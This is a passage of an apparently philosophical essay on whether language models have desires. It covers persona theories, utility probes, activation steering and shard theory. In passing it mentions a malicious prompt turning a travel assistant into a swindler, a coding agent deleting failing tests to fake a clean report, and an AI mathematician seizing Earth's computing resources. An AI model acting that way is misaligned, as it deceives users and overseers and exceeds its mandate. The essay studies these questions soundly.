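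The same persona may then want opposite things at once, as when Claude Opus 4.5 bargained for both the buyer and the seller of the folding bike. If both copies were the same Assistant, its lasting desire can't have been about the price. It might have wanted to do well for its client, but then that fixed further goal explains both copies' behaviour, and premise 3 is false.

A commenter on pauldfr's blog worries that much talk about personas comes from a misguided attempt to find one set of beliefs and desires for a whole model, when each conversation has its own agent. Beckmann and Butlin don't choose between the virtual instance view and the two persona views. Their case for personas also depends on real boundaries between personas. If the Assistant changes gradually into Aura, we have no principled way to say where one bearer ends and the other begins.

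### Three hard cases

The candidates give different answers when a conversation changes character, contains two characters, or moves to another model.

| Bearer | The persona changes halfway | One model writes two opposed characters | A second model takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | One bearer with both sets of aims | One bearer | Two bearers |
| Physical instance | Depends only on which machines do the work | Depends only on which machines do the work | Depends on which machines do the work |
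| Virtual instance | One bearer whose desires change | One bearer, the writer | Two bearers |
| Thread | One bearer whose desires change | One bearer, the writer | One bearer |
| Persona in one conversation | Two bearers, one after the other | One bearer, unless the characters are full personas | Two bearers |
| Persona across conversations | Two bearers, which may also be active elsewhere | One bearer, unless the characters are full personas | Two bearers, one for each model |

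Suppose a travel assistant is looking for a cheap ticket when a malicious prompt turns it into a swindler who sells worthless insurance. A defender of the virtual instance can say that the same agent has changed, as people usually say of Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose personality changed after an iron rod passed through his brain. The swindler still has access to everything the assistant learned, including the customer's budget. On the instance-persona view, the swindler is a new agent that starts with the assistant's memories. Keeling and Street think that one character can persist through a gradual change, but that a sudden change may replace it.

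To predict the swindler's actions, an observer needs the information from before the change and the aims from after it. The beliefs therefore seem to belong to the instance and the desires to the persona. But a belief and a desire explain an action only if the same agent has both, so anyone who holds the persona view has to claim that the new agent inherits the old one's beliefs.

The second case comes from Marks and colleagues. A version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 without post-training continued a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, and it had David give her a lukewarm reference. No single aim about the job explains what both characters do. But if a user asks a chatbot for such a story and then says that Linda should win, the chatbot will probably make David fail, however much he wants the job. We can predict this from a desire to write what the user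 asks for, but not from David's desire for the job. The chatbot is then in Roberta's position, and Linda and David are like the queen and the bard.

A model can take on a character more or less thoroughly. Beckmann and Butlin cite evidence that a helpful assistant playing Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, still refuses harmful requests, whereas a model in which researchers have induced Voldemort more thoroughly does not. The refusal is a sign that the Assistant's desires still affect what the model does while it plays the role. Sonnet without post-training has no Assistant, so the best candidate for Roberta's counterpart is the story's implied author, who exists only as long as the story does.

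The third case arose in Menon and colleagues' experiment, when newer models took over conversations from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. If the desires belong to the conversation, the agent recovered its old desire when GPT-5.1 took over and kept its new one when Qwen3-235B did. But an observer could not have predicted this difference from the conversation's history, because both models received the same kind of history. The observer also had to know which model was taking over, which favours treating that model as a new agent that reads its predecessor's records.

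### Whether smaller bearers make the reply too easy

This may seem to make premise 4 too easy to reject. The booking model described earlier exchanged its ticket whenever the user's wording switched between "trip" and "journey". We could say that each message created a new agent, which wanted one kind of ticket for as long as it existed, so that every desire was stable. We could do the same for a broken calculator by counting a new agent for every sum. This is similar to including the context in the outcome, which gives a utility function that fits any behaviour.

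The best reply is that a bearer of desires also has to help us predict behaviour in many situations. Beckmann and Butlin say that Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman look for entities whose behaviour we can predict from a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system too finely. An agent that lasts for one message meets no obstacles, so we can't find out whether its desire would survive one. By contrast, a coding agent that lasts for a whole conversation meets three failed tests, and its desire could have disappeared after any of them.

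We also have to decide where one bearer of desires ends and another begins before we look at what each one wants. A virtual instance begins and ends with its conversation, so we can identify it without referring to its desires. Personas are more difficult because Beckmann and Butlin define them as stable profiles of behaviour, so anything with unstable desires would not count as a persona. The measurements by Lu and colleagues help because they locate the Assistant persona by the model's activations. An observer can therefore check whether the model's goals change when its activations leave the Assistant region and stay the same when they remain there.

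By this standard, treating the virtual instance as the bearer of desires is useful for long tasks but not for single questions like those Trhlik and colleagues asked. Even if each instance had a stable preference while it answered, knowing this would not help the observer predict what the next instance would choose. The observer could predict that only from what instances in similar contexts had in common, such as their tendency to favour poorer countries in vlog scripts. That tendency belongs to the model, or to a persona that appears in many conversations.

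Goldstein and Lederman propose that instances generally want to be helpful, honest and harmless, and also want whatever the prompt asks of them. An observer can therefore assume some of an instance's desires at the start of a new conversation. Beckmann and Butlin reply that this proposal does not predict Aura, who can appear without any instruction, and that adding a small number of personas would improve the predictions. The number has to stay small, because a theory that needed a new persona for every surprising response would be no better than one that assumed a new agent for every message.

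Goldstein and Levinstein's original reply put the chess game and the poem in separate conversations. But suppose a user plays chess, asks for a poem and then haggles over a bicycle, all in one conversation. One virtual instance then has three successive goals, and dividing it at each request would be too easy a solution. The Assistant persona may well be active throughout, since Lu and colleagues found that well-defined tasks tend to keep a model in it, although requests for a particular literary voice can move the model away from it. If the Assistant wants to do what the user asks, that stable desire explains all three goals, and premises 3 and 4 are both false. If it has no such desire, premise 4 may be true of this conversation, even though each goal can guide the model around obstacles until the user moves on.

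## What inside a language model could play the part of a desire

A standing desire to do what the user asks would explain why a language model plays chess, writes a poem and haggles over a bicycle in one conversation. But it might do all three without one, just as a person might go to work every morning out of habit. According to representationalism, the belief-desire model applies only if something inside the system plays the role of a desire, so we have to look for one among the numbers the language model computes.

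### What representationalists require

Suppose a travel assistant wants a customer to reach Leeds by noon. For a representationalist, the assistant must have an inner state whose content is about the customer being in Leeds by noon, not just about trains. The state must also influence action through the assistant's beliefs. The same state should lead it to recommend the 10:15 train if it believes the train is running, and a coach if it believes the train is not. Finally, the assistant must use the state in different situations, such as booking a ticket and warning the customer about a tight connection.

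Philosophers disagree about what gives a state its content. Goldstein and Levinstein survey several proposed conditions, including that the state carries information about the world, helps to cause behaviour, or arose through selection. They argue that language models' activations meet each condition, but that having beliefs and desires also requires robust dispositions to act.

Habits do not work through beliefs in the way desires must. In a 2026 talk, *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin describes someone who turns left at a junction because of past conditioning. Reaching the junction causes the turn, but the person need not think well of anything on the left. Backing away from a cobra, by contrast, implies a negative evaluation of the cobra. Butlin was asking what it takes to have experiences that feel good or bad, but a theory of desire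 needs the same distinction.

AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, evaluates moves by their consequences. It includes a network that rates possible future positions. The program works out which moves lead to which positions and becomes more likely to play moves that lead to highly rated ones. A deep Q-network, another kind of game-playing program, rates each action directly. Butlin thinks these ratings are more like feelings of motivation, because they result from evaluating an action and are not an input to further thinking. AlphaGo's design is closer to belief and desire, since it keeps its ratings of positions separate from its information about how to reach them.

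### Which standards for belief carry over

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards an inner state should meet to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. We can ask which of them also apply to desires.

*Accuracy* does not carry over directly from beliefs to desires. A model's beliefs should usually be true on subjects it knows about, but a desire for the customer to be in Leeds is not defective just because the customer is still in York. For desires, the researcher's measurement has to be accurate. A number meant to show how much a model wants something should match the model's choices and change when they change.

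*Coherence* applies to desires in a weaker form than it does to beliefs. A person shouldn't believe both that a train is running and that it isn't, but they can reasonably want two things they can't both have. Coherence applies better to the overall ranking that results from weighing such desires. Someone who ranks A above B and B above C should not rank C above A.

*Uniformity* requires a model to encode its beliefs in the same way on different subjects, so that a method for detecting beliefs about geography also works for chemistry. The equivalent requirement for desire is compatible with changing goals. A model could want different things in different contexts but encode how much it wants them on the same scale, just as a thermometer uses one scale in both an oven and a freezer.

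*Use* applies fully to desires, because a state that never affects what the model does cannot be a desire. The standard for a desire should also require that the effect depend on the model's beliefs, as it does when the assistant recommends a coach.

### Desire as a matter of reward

Timothy Schroeder proposed a different test in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004). He argued that wanting something for its own sake means treating it as a reward. When football supporters see their team score, their brains represent the goal, and this contributes to a signal that changes what they learn. Schroeder later defended the theory with Nomy Arpaly. On their view, desires typically cause action, but this is not what makes them desires.

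Developers often use rewards in post-training, but this doesn't by itself show that the theory fits language models. The rewards usually come from people or from a separate program that scores the answers, and training can work without the language model representing anything as a reward. Butlin points out that in the standard method, the reward arrives after the network has processed its input, so it affects only the weights, and therefore later behaviour.

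One exception is *algorithm distillation*, in which developers train a model on records of another program's gradual improvement at a task. The resulting model can connect rewards in its context with its earlier observations and actions, and then act differently without any change to its weights. A chatbot given the feedback "perfect, more like that" may do something similar.

But most people would be reluctant to say that a coding agent wants nothing just because its weights have stopped changing. It still tries other approaches when tests fail. Similarly, a person who could no longer form new habits could still want lunch. Butlin's chapter "Desire in AI" (listed as forthcoming on PhilPeople) suggests that cases from AI can help us assess proposed conditions for desire, and the coding agent seems to be such a case. It gives us a reason to treat Schroeder's theory as an account of how animals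 acquire and maintain desires, rather than of what every desire must be.

### Standing evaluations

The simplest candidate for a desire in a language model is an internal rating of each option that determines which one the model chooses. Suppose a model picks Germany for news articles and Japan for vlog scripts, and now has to pick one of them for a podcast, a context in which nobody has tested it. On this account, the model rates both countries for the podcast and picks the one with the higher rating, so an observer who could read the ratings would know the choice in advance.

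Researchers look for such ratings with a *linear probe*, a formula that estimates some quantity from a model's activations:

û = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Here x₁ to xₙ are the activations. Researchers choose the weights w₁ to wₙ and the constant b so that the estimate û comes as close as possible to a quantity they have measured another way. Mazeika and colleagues trained probes to recover the utilities they had fitted to models' choices. The probes predicted choices better in larger models, where they did almost as well as the fitted utilities.

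A successful probe doesn't show that a model uses what the probe finds. Goldstein and Levinstein illustrate this with Othello-GPT, a language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Probes could tell from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. But the activations might have recorded only the moves, and the probe might have learned the rules and computed the board from those moves. Researchers can check this by editing the activations so that a black square reads as white. If the model then makes moves that suit the altered board, it was using the information about the board in its activations.

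A probe for utility could mislead in the same way, by detecting that a task involves maths and giving it a high score because the model usually chooses maths. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues tested for this in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026). They had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, which included maths problems, everyday requests and harmful requests. They fitted utilities to the choices and trained a probe on 4,000 of the tasks. On new tasks, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.87 with the measured utilities for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. Both correlations stayed above 0.8 on topics left out of training. A probe based on a separate program that encodes the content of a text did less well.

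The estimates also followed changes in preference. In one test, Gilg and colleagues gave the models a ten-sentence biography and changed only the sentence about interests. They compared a version that expressed an interest in something with one that expressed a dislike of it. The probe ranked the matching task first out of 50 in 36 of 40 comparisons for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen. A probe that detected only the subject of each task would have given the same ratings under both biographies.

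To find out whether the rating drives choice, they added it to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other:

h ← h + c × n × w for one task, and h ← h − c × n × w for the other

Here h is the list of activations for a token, w is the direction the probe found, scaled to a length of 1, and n is the average length of h at that layer. With c at 0.06, the change is 6% of that average. Gemma then chose the task with the higher rating about 99% of the time. When the researchers reversed the signs, it chose that task about 1% of the time. Changes of the same size in a random direction had no effect.

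So in Gemma, the probed quantity drives choice. In Qwen, the same kind of edit had no comparable effect, even though the probe was more accurate. Qwen may use the rating in a way that this edit does not affect, or the probe may be extracting information that Qwen does not use, which is also a worry about Othello-GPT.

Even in Gemma, the rating could be something other than a desire. It was higher for true statements than for false ones, and this difference reversed when Gemma played a compulsive liar. The rating might therefore represent approval, or what it would be fitting to say, rather than what the model wants. Butlin's "Directive Content" (2020) asks what makes a representation an instruction to act rather than a description of an action's value. The same question applies to Gemma's rating, which affects choice as an instruction would but could also be a belief about which option is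 better, combined with a separate disposition to choose the better option.

The rating is also about tasks, and Gilg and colleagues tested whether it affected which task the model did. The writing-competition experiment instead tested outcomes, and models did not write better for the ones they preferred. *Do LLMs have desires* also reports that a larger gap in utility between the outcomes did not lead to a larger gain in writing quality. A commenter there suggested looking inside the models to test whether they could tell that the scenario was fake. We could also raise Gemma's rating for the words that describe the sponsor's project, such as saving 60 giant pandas, and see whether its essay improves. If it does, the rating can make the model work for an outcome as well as choose a task.

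*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to run such tests without telling the model how to act. Earlier studies typically gave explicit instructions, so it was unclear whether the model's behaviour came from its preferences or from its ability to follow instructions. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) argues more generally that methods that match inner states to beliefs and desires are too fragile unless grounded in behaviour. Gilg and colleagues started from behaviour, but only from single choices. A stronger experiment would wait until a coding agent's software failed a test, then lower the agent's rating for working software. If the agent then gave up sooner, the rating would be helping to sustain its effort, as a desire does.

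This account suggests how a language model might implement desires, with one lasting scale and ratings that the context can change. It does not replace the belief-desire model.

### Simulated characters

A language model might also produce goal-directed text by predicting what someone with a goal would write. "Simulators" (2022), a LessWrong post by a writer known as Janus, compares a pretrained model to the laws of physics. Those laws allow for a chess player who wants checkmate, but the desire belongs to the player. Janus argued that the model similarly simulates characters who have goals, and that we should not attribute those goals to the model.

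Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds illustrated a similar view with the game of twenty questions in "Role play with large language models" (2023). A person picks an object at the start and sticks to it. A chatbot can say that it has thought of an object and answer the questions without having settled on one. When the user gives up, it names something that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits. Until it names an object, its answers are compatible with many characters, each with a different object in mind.

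The chatbot's character therefore claimed to have an intention, but there may have been nothing in the chatbot that corresponded to it. The demonstration is less informative about goals, though. Each time the user repeats the last step, the chatbot tries to name an object that fits, so the goal of playing consistently stays the same. Similarly, if a coding agent generated ten responses to the same failed test, they might contain ten different repairs, all aimed at making the test pass.

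An observer who accepts this account would predict which country the model would choose for a podcast by asking who is likely to present it. A presenter who covers elections might choose Germany, and one who reviews restaurants might choose Japan. This helps only if the context gives enough information about the presenter.

Janus wrote before ChatGPT's release, and post-training has since made one character, the Assistant, the default in most conversations. Developers now also train many models to reason in writing before they answer. Such a model can write "teapot" in its reasoning before the first question. If the application keeps that reasoning in the context, the model should name a teapot every time. Claude's plan to rhyme on "rabbit" shows that a model can also settle on something in its activations before writing it down.

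Post-training could in principle have given models evaluations of their own that do not belong to any character. However, Butlin thinks that the rating Gilg and colleagues found comes more from modelling personas than from reward training. Pretraining encourages a model to represent what people favour, since this helps it predict what they will write. In *How's it going reinforcement learning in language models* (2026), which summarises work with David Chalmers and Pavel Izmailov, Andy Han reports that reward training uses a distinction between good and bad that the model already represents. If Butlin and Han are both right, post-training has adapted an evaluative scale that the model learned by predicting text.

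The experiments on personas support part of this picture. Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma an evil persona whose preferences had a correlation of −0.15 with the Assistant's. Their probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.24 with the evil persona's preferences. If the probe had measured only what the Assistant would prefer, that correlation should have been about −0.15 too. A correlation of 0.24 is weak, but it suggests that the personas partly share a scale and place tasks differently on it. Raising the rating of a helpful task also made the evil persona choose it, so the rating does more than strengthen obedience to the persona's description.

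The sharing has limits. When Gilg and colleagues compared the ordinary Qwen with a version further trained to be a sadist, a probe for one gave almost no information about the other. Larger models may keep their personas more separate, or further training may change the scale more than a prompt does. They also looked for a single set of preferences behind all the personas, as there might be if one agent were playing every part, and found no clear sign of one.

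The simulation account accepts that there are beliefs and desires but attributes them to the characters a model simulates. It is weak where it distinguishes representing a character's desire from having one. Shakespeare could represent Macbeth's ambition without trying to seize a throne, but a coding agent that represents its character as wanting the tests to pass edits the files. If that representation guides the system's actions, adapts to its beliefs and persists through failure, it is hard to say what else it would need to do to count as a desire.

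### Drives that a context switches on

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out *shard theory* on LessWrong in 2022. According to the theory, when an agent's action earns a reward, training reinforces the computations that led to the action, and these become more likely to influence the agent in similar situations. A *shard* is a group of computations reinforced by the same kind of reward. In Pope and Turner's example, a baby who likes juice may at first only reach for juice that is in front of it, but as it learns more about the world, the same drive can lead it to look for juice elsewhere.

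On this account, an agent has many drives, and the situation determines which are active. The model's choice for the podcast would depend on whether podcasts activate the drives it acquired for news, the ones it acquired for vlogs, or both. If both are active, it might choose a compromise, such as an episode on Japanese elections.

The best-known evidence comes from a small network that moves a mouse through mazes. Its developers had trained it to reach cheese that was always near the top right corner. In "Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network" (2023), Ulisse Mini, Peli Grietzer and colleagues studied its behavior when the cheese was elsewhere. The mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top right corner. It was more likely to go to the cheese if the cheese was close to the point where the two routes separated. The network therefore seemed to have two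 goals, whose influence depended on the situation.

Mini and colleagues found eleven *channels*, grids of activations laid out like the maze, that tracked the position of the cheese. They could often make the mouse go to a different place by increasing the activation at the matching point on one of these grids. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top right of the maze.

The channels track where the cheese is, so editing them may have given the network something like a false belief about the cheese and left its desire for cheese unchanged, even though it is natural to describe the edit as moving the network's goal. The network only outputs movements, so we can't ask it where the cheese is. Its state may be one of Millikan's "pushmi-pullyu" representations, which both describe the world and direct action. A language model would allow a better test, because it can answer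 questions as well as act. If an edit made it go to the wrong place and say that the cheese was there, we would probably have changed a belief. If it gave the right location but still went elsewhere, we would have better evidence of a changed desire.

Shard theory's main weakness as an account of language models is that this evidence comes from a far smaller system that learned a single task from rewards, whereas a language model learns most of what it knows by predicting text. The theory is also too easy to fit to any behaviour if we can add a new drive for every surprising choice. To avoid this, we would have to identify a drive in some contexts, by its effects or its activations, and then predict where else it would appear.

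A Humean can accept nearly all of shard theory. Smith's account doesn't require a desire to be active all the time. People who want a drink only when they are thirsty still want one then. If the mouse's drive for cheese takes it around walls to the cheese, the drive is a desire while it is active. On the dispositional theory of desire, the mouse can also have a lasting desire between those times, if it remains disposed to go to the cheese whenever the cheese is close enough. Schroeder opposes this theory but, according to *AI Wellbeing*, calls it the "standard theory".

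One might reply that some drives are not desires even while they are active. Butlin (2017), in *Why Hunger is not a Desire*, distinguishes desires from basic drives such as hunger. Experiments by the psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine help explain why. Rats that had learned to press a lever for food when they were not hungry did not press it more when they became hungry, unless they had previously eaten that food while hungry. Hunger made the rats value the food more only after they had learned that it was good to eat when hungry.

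A prompt for a vlog script may work like hunger, which changes what an animal wants without being a desire itself. The Humean can agree, because a hungry rat that has learned about the food does want it. The Humean needs only some state that is active in the context and guides action in the right way. Shard theory therefore describes how an agent might acquire desires and switch between them. It replaces the belief-desire model only if the drives turn out to be habits, like the rat's habit of turning left at the junction.

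### Roles and practices

The Humean reply assumes that an agent acts to bring something about, but some agents may care more about how they act than about what results. Peli Grietzer, who worked on the maze study, argues in *After Orthogonality* (The Gradient, 2026) that rational people don't have goals and that rational AI systems shouldn't either. In his view, people instead fit their actions to *practices*, such as mathematics, art and friendship. A practice includes standards for judging actions, and actions that meet those standards tend to make further good actions possible.

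Grietzer's main example is the mathematician Terence Tao's description of good mathematics, which builds on earlier achievements and encourages later ones. An excellent proof has value beyond the future proofs it leads to, but a mathematician who didn't care whether it led to any would be missing something. Grietzer's slogan for this pattern is "promote x x-ingly". For instance, an honest agent tries to bring about more honesty, but only by honest means.

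Grietzer also suggests a rule that would produce this behaviour:

value of an action = f(how well it meets the standard) + g(how well the agent's later actions are expected to meet it)

Both f and g have upper limits, and g's is lower. Suppose the limits are 10 for f and 2 for g. A lie that reduces f from 10 to 3 is never worthwhile, however much honesty it would make possible later, because g can add at most 2 points. But the agent might accept a slightly less frank answer, which reduces f from 10 to 9, if this raises g from 0 to 2.

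An observer who accepts this account would predict the podcast from what makes a good podcast, not from which country the model likes. The account also predicts which methods a model will avoid. For example, it predicts that a coding agent that treats programming as a practice will not delete failing tests, even if deleting them would produce a clean report.

The rule is itself a utility function, and Grietzer accepts that we can rewrite any policy as one. An agent of this kind may even maximise expected utility, although its utility function would look unnatural. Grietzer instead objects to a picture of deliberation in which an agent evaluates outcomes separately from the actions that lead to them. We can check whether an agent fits that picture by holding the rest of the world's history fixed and asking how much it matters to the agent whether it performed the action itself.

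Practices don't clearly replace desires, either. A mathematician who wants to do excellent mathematics has what Davidson called a pro attitude towards actions of a certain kind, and she also needs beliefs about which proof would be excellent. Grietzer could answer that the standards develop along with the practice, so nobody can fully state in advance what she wants. But people often want things they can't yet describe, such as a good title for a book.

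Grietzer relies on human examples and on arguments about how AI systems could and should work, not on tests of language models. The limits of a practice are also hard to define. Grietzer asks whether an AI mathematician is still doing mathematics when it opens a programming console, searches for papers, or takes over the Earth's resources for computing power. If we decide after the fact that whatever the model did was part of the practice, we can't use the account to predict what a model will do.

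We could test this with the probe for ratings. Suppose a coding agent can either repair a program or delete the failing tests, and both would produce the same clean report. We could compare Gemma's ratings of the two options after telling it that nobody will inspect the code. Equal ratings would suggest that it values only the report. If it rated the repair higher, it might value good programming, or it might just want the program to work. To separate these, we could make both options leave the user with an equally good program, for example by saying that a colleague will replace the code and restore the tests tomorrow. If Gemma still rated the repair higher, that would be evidence that its desires include how it does the work.
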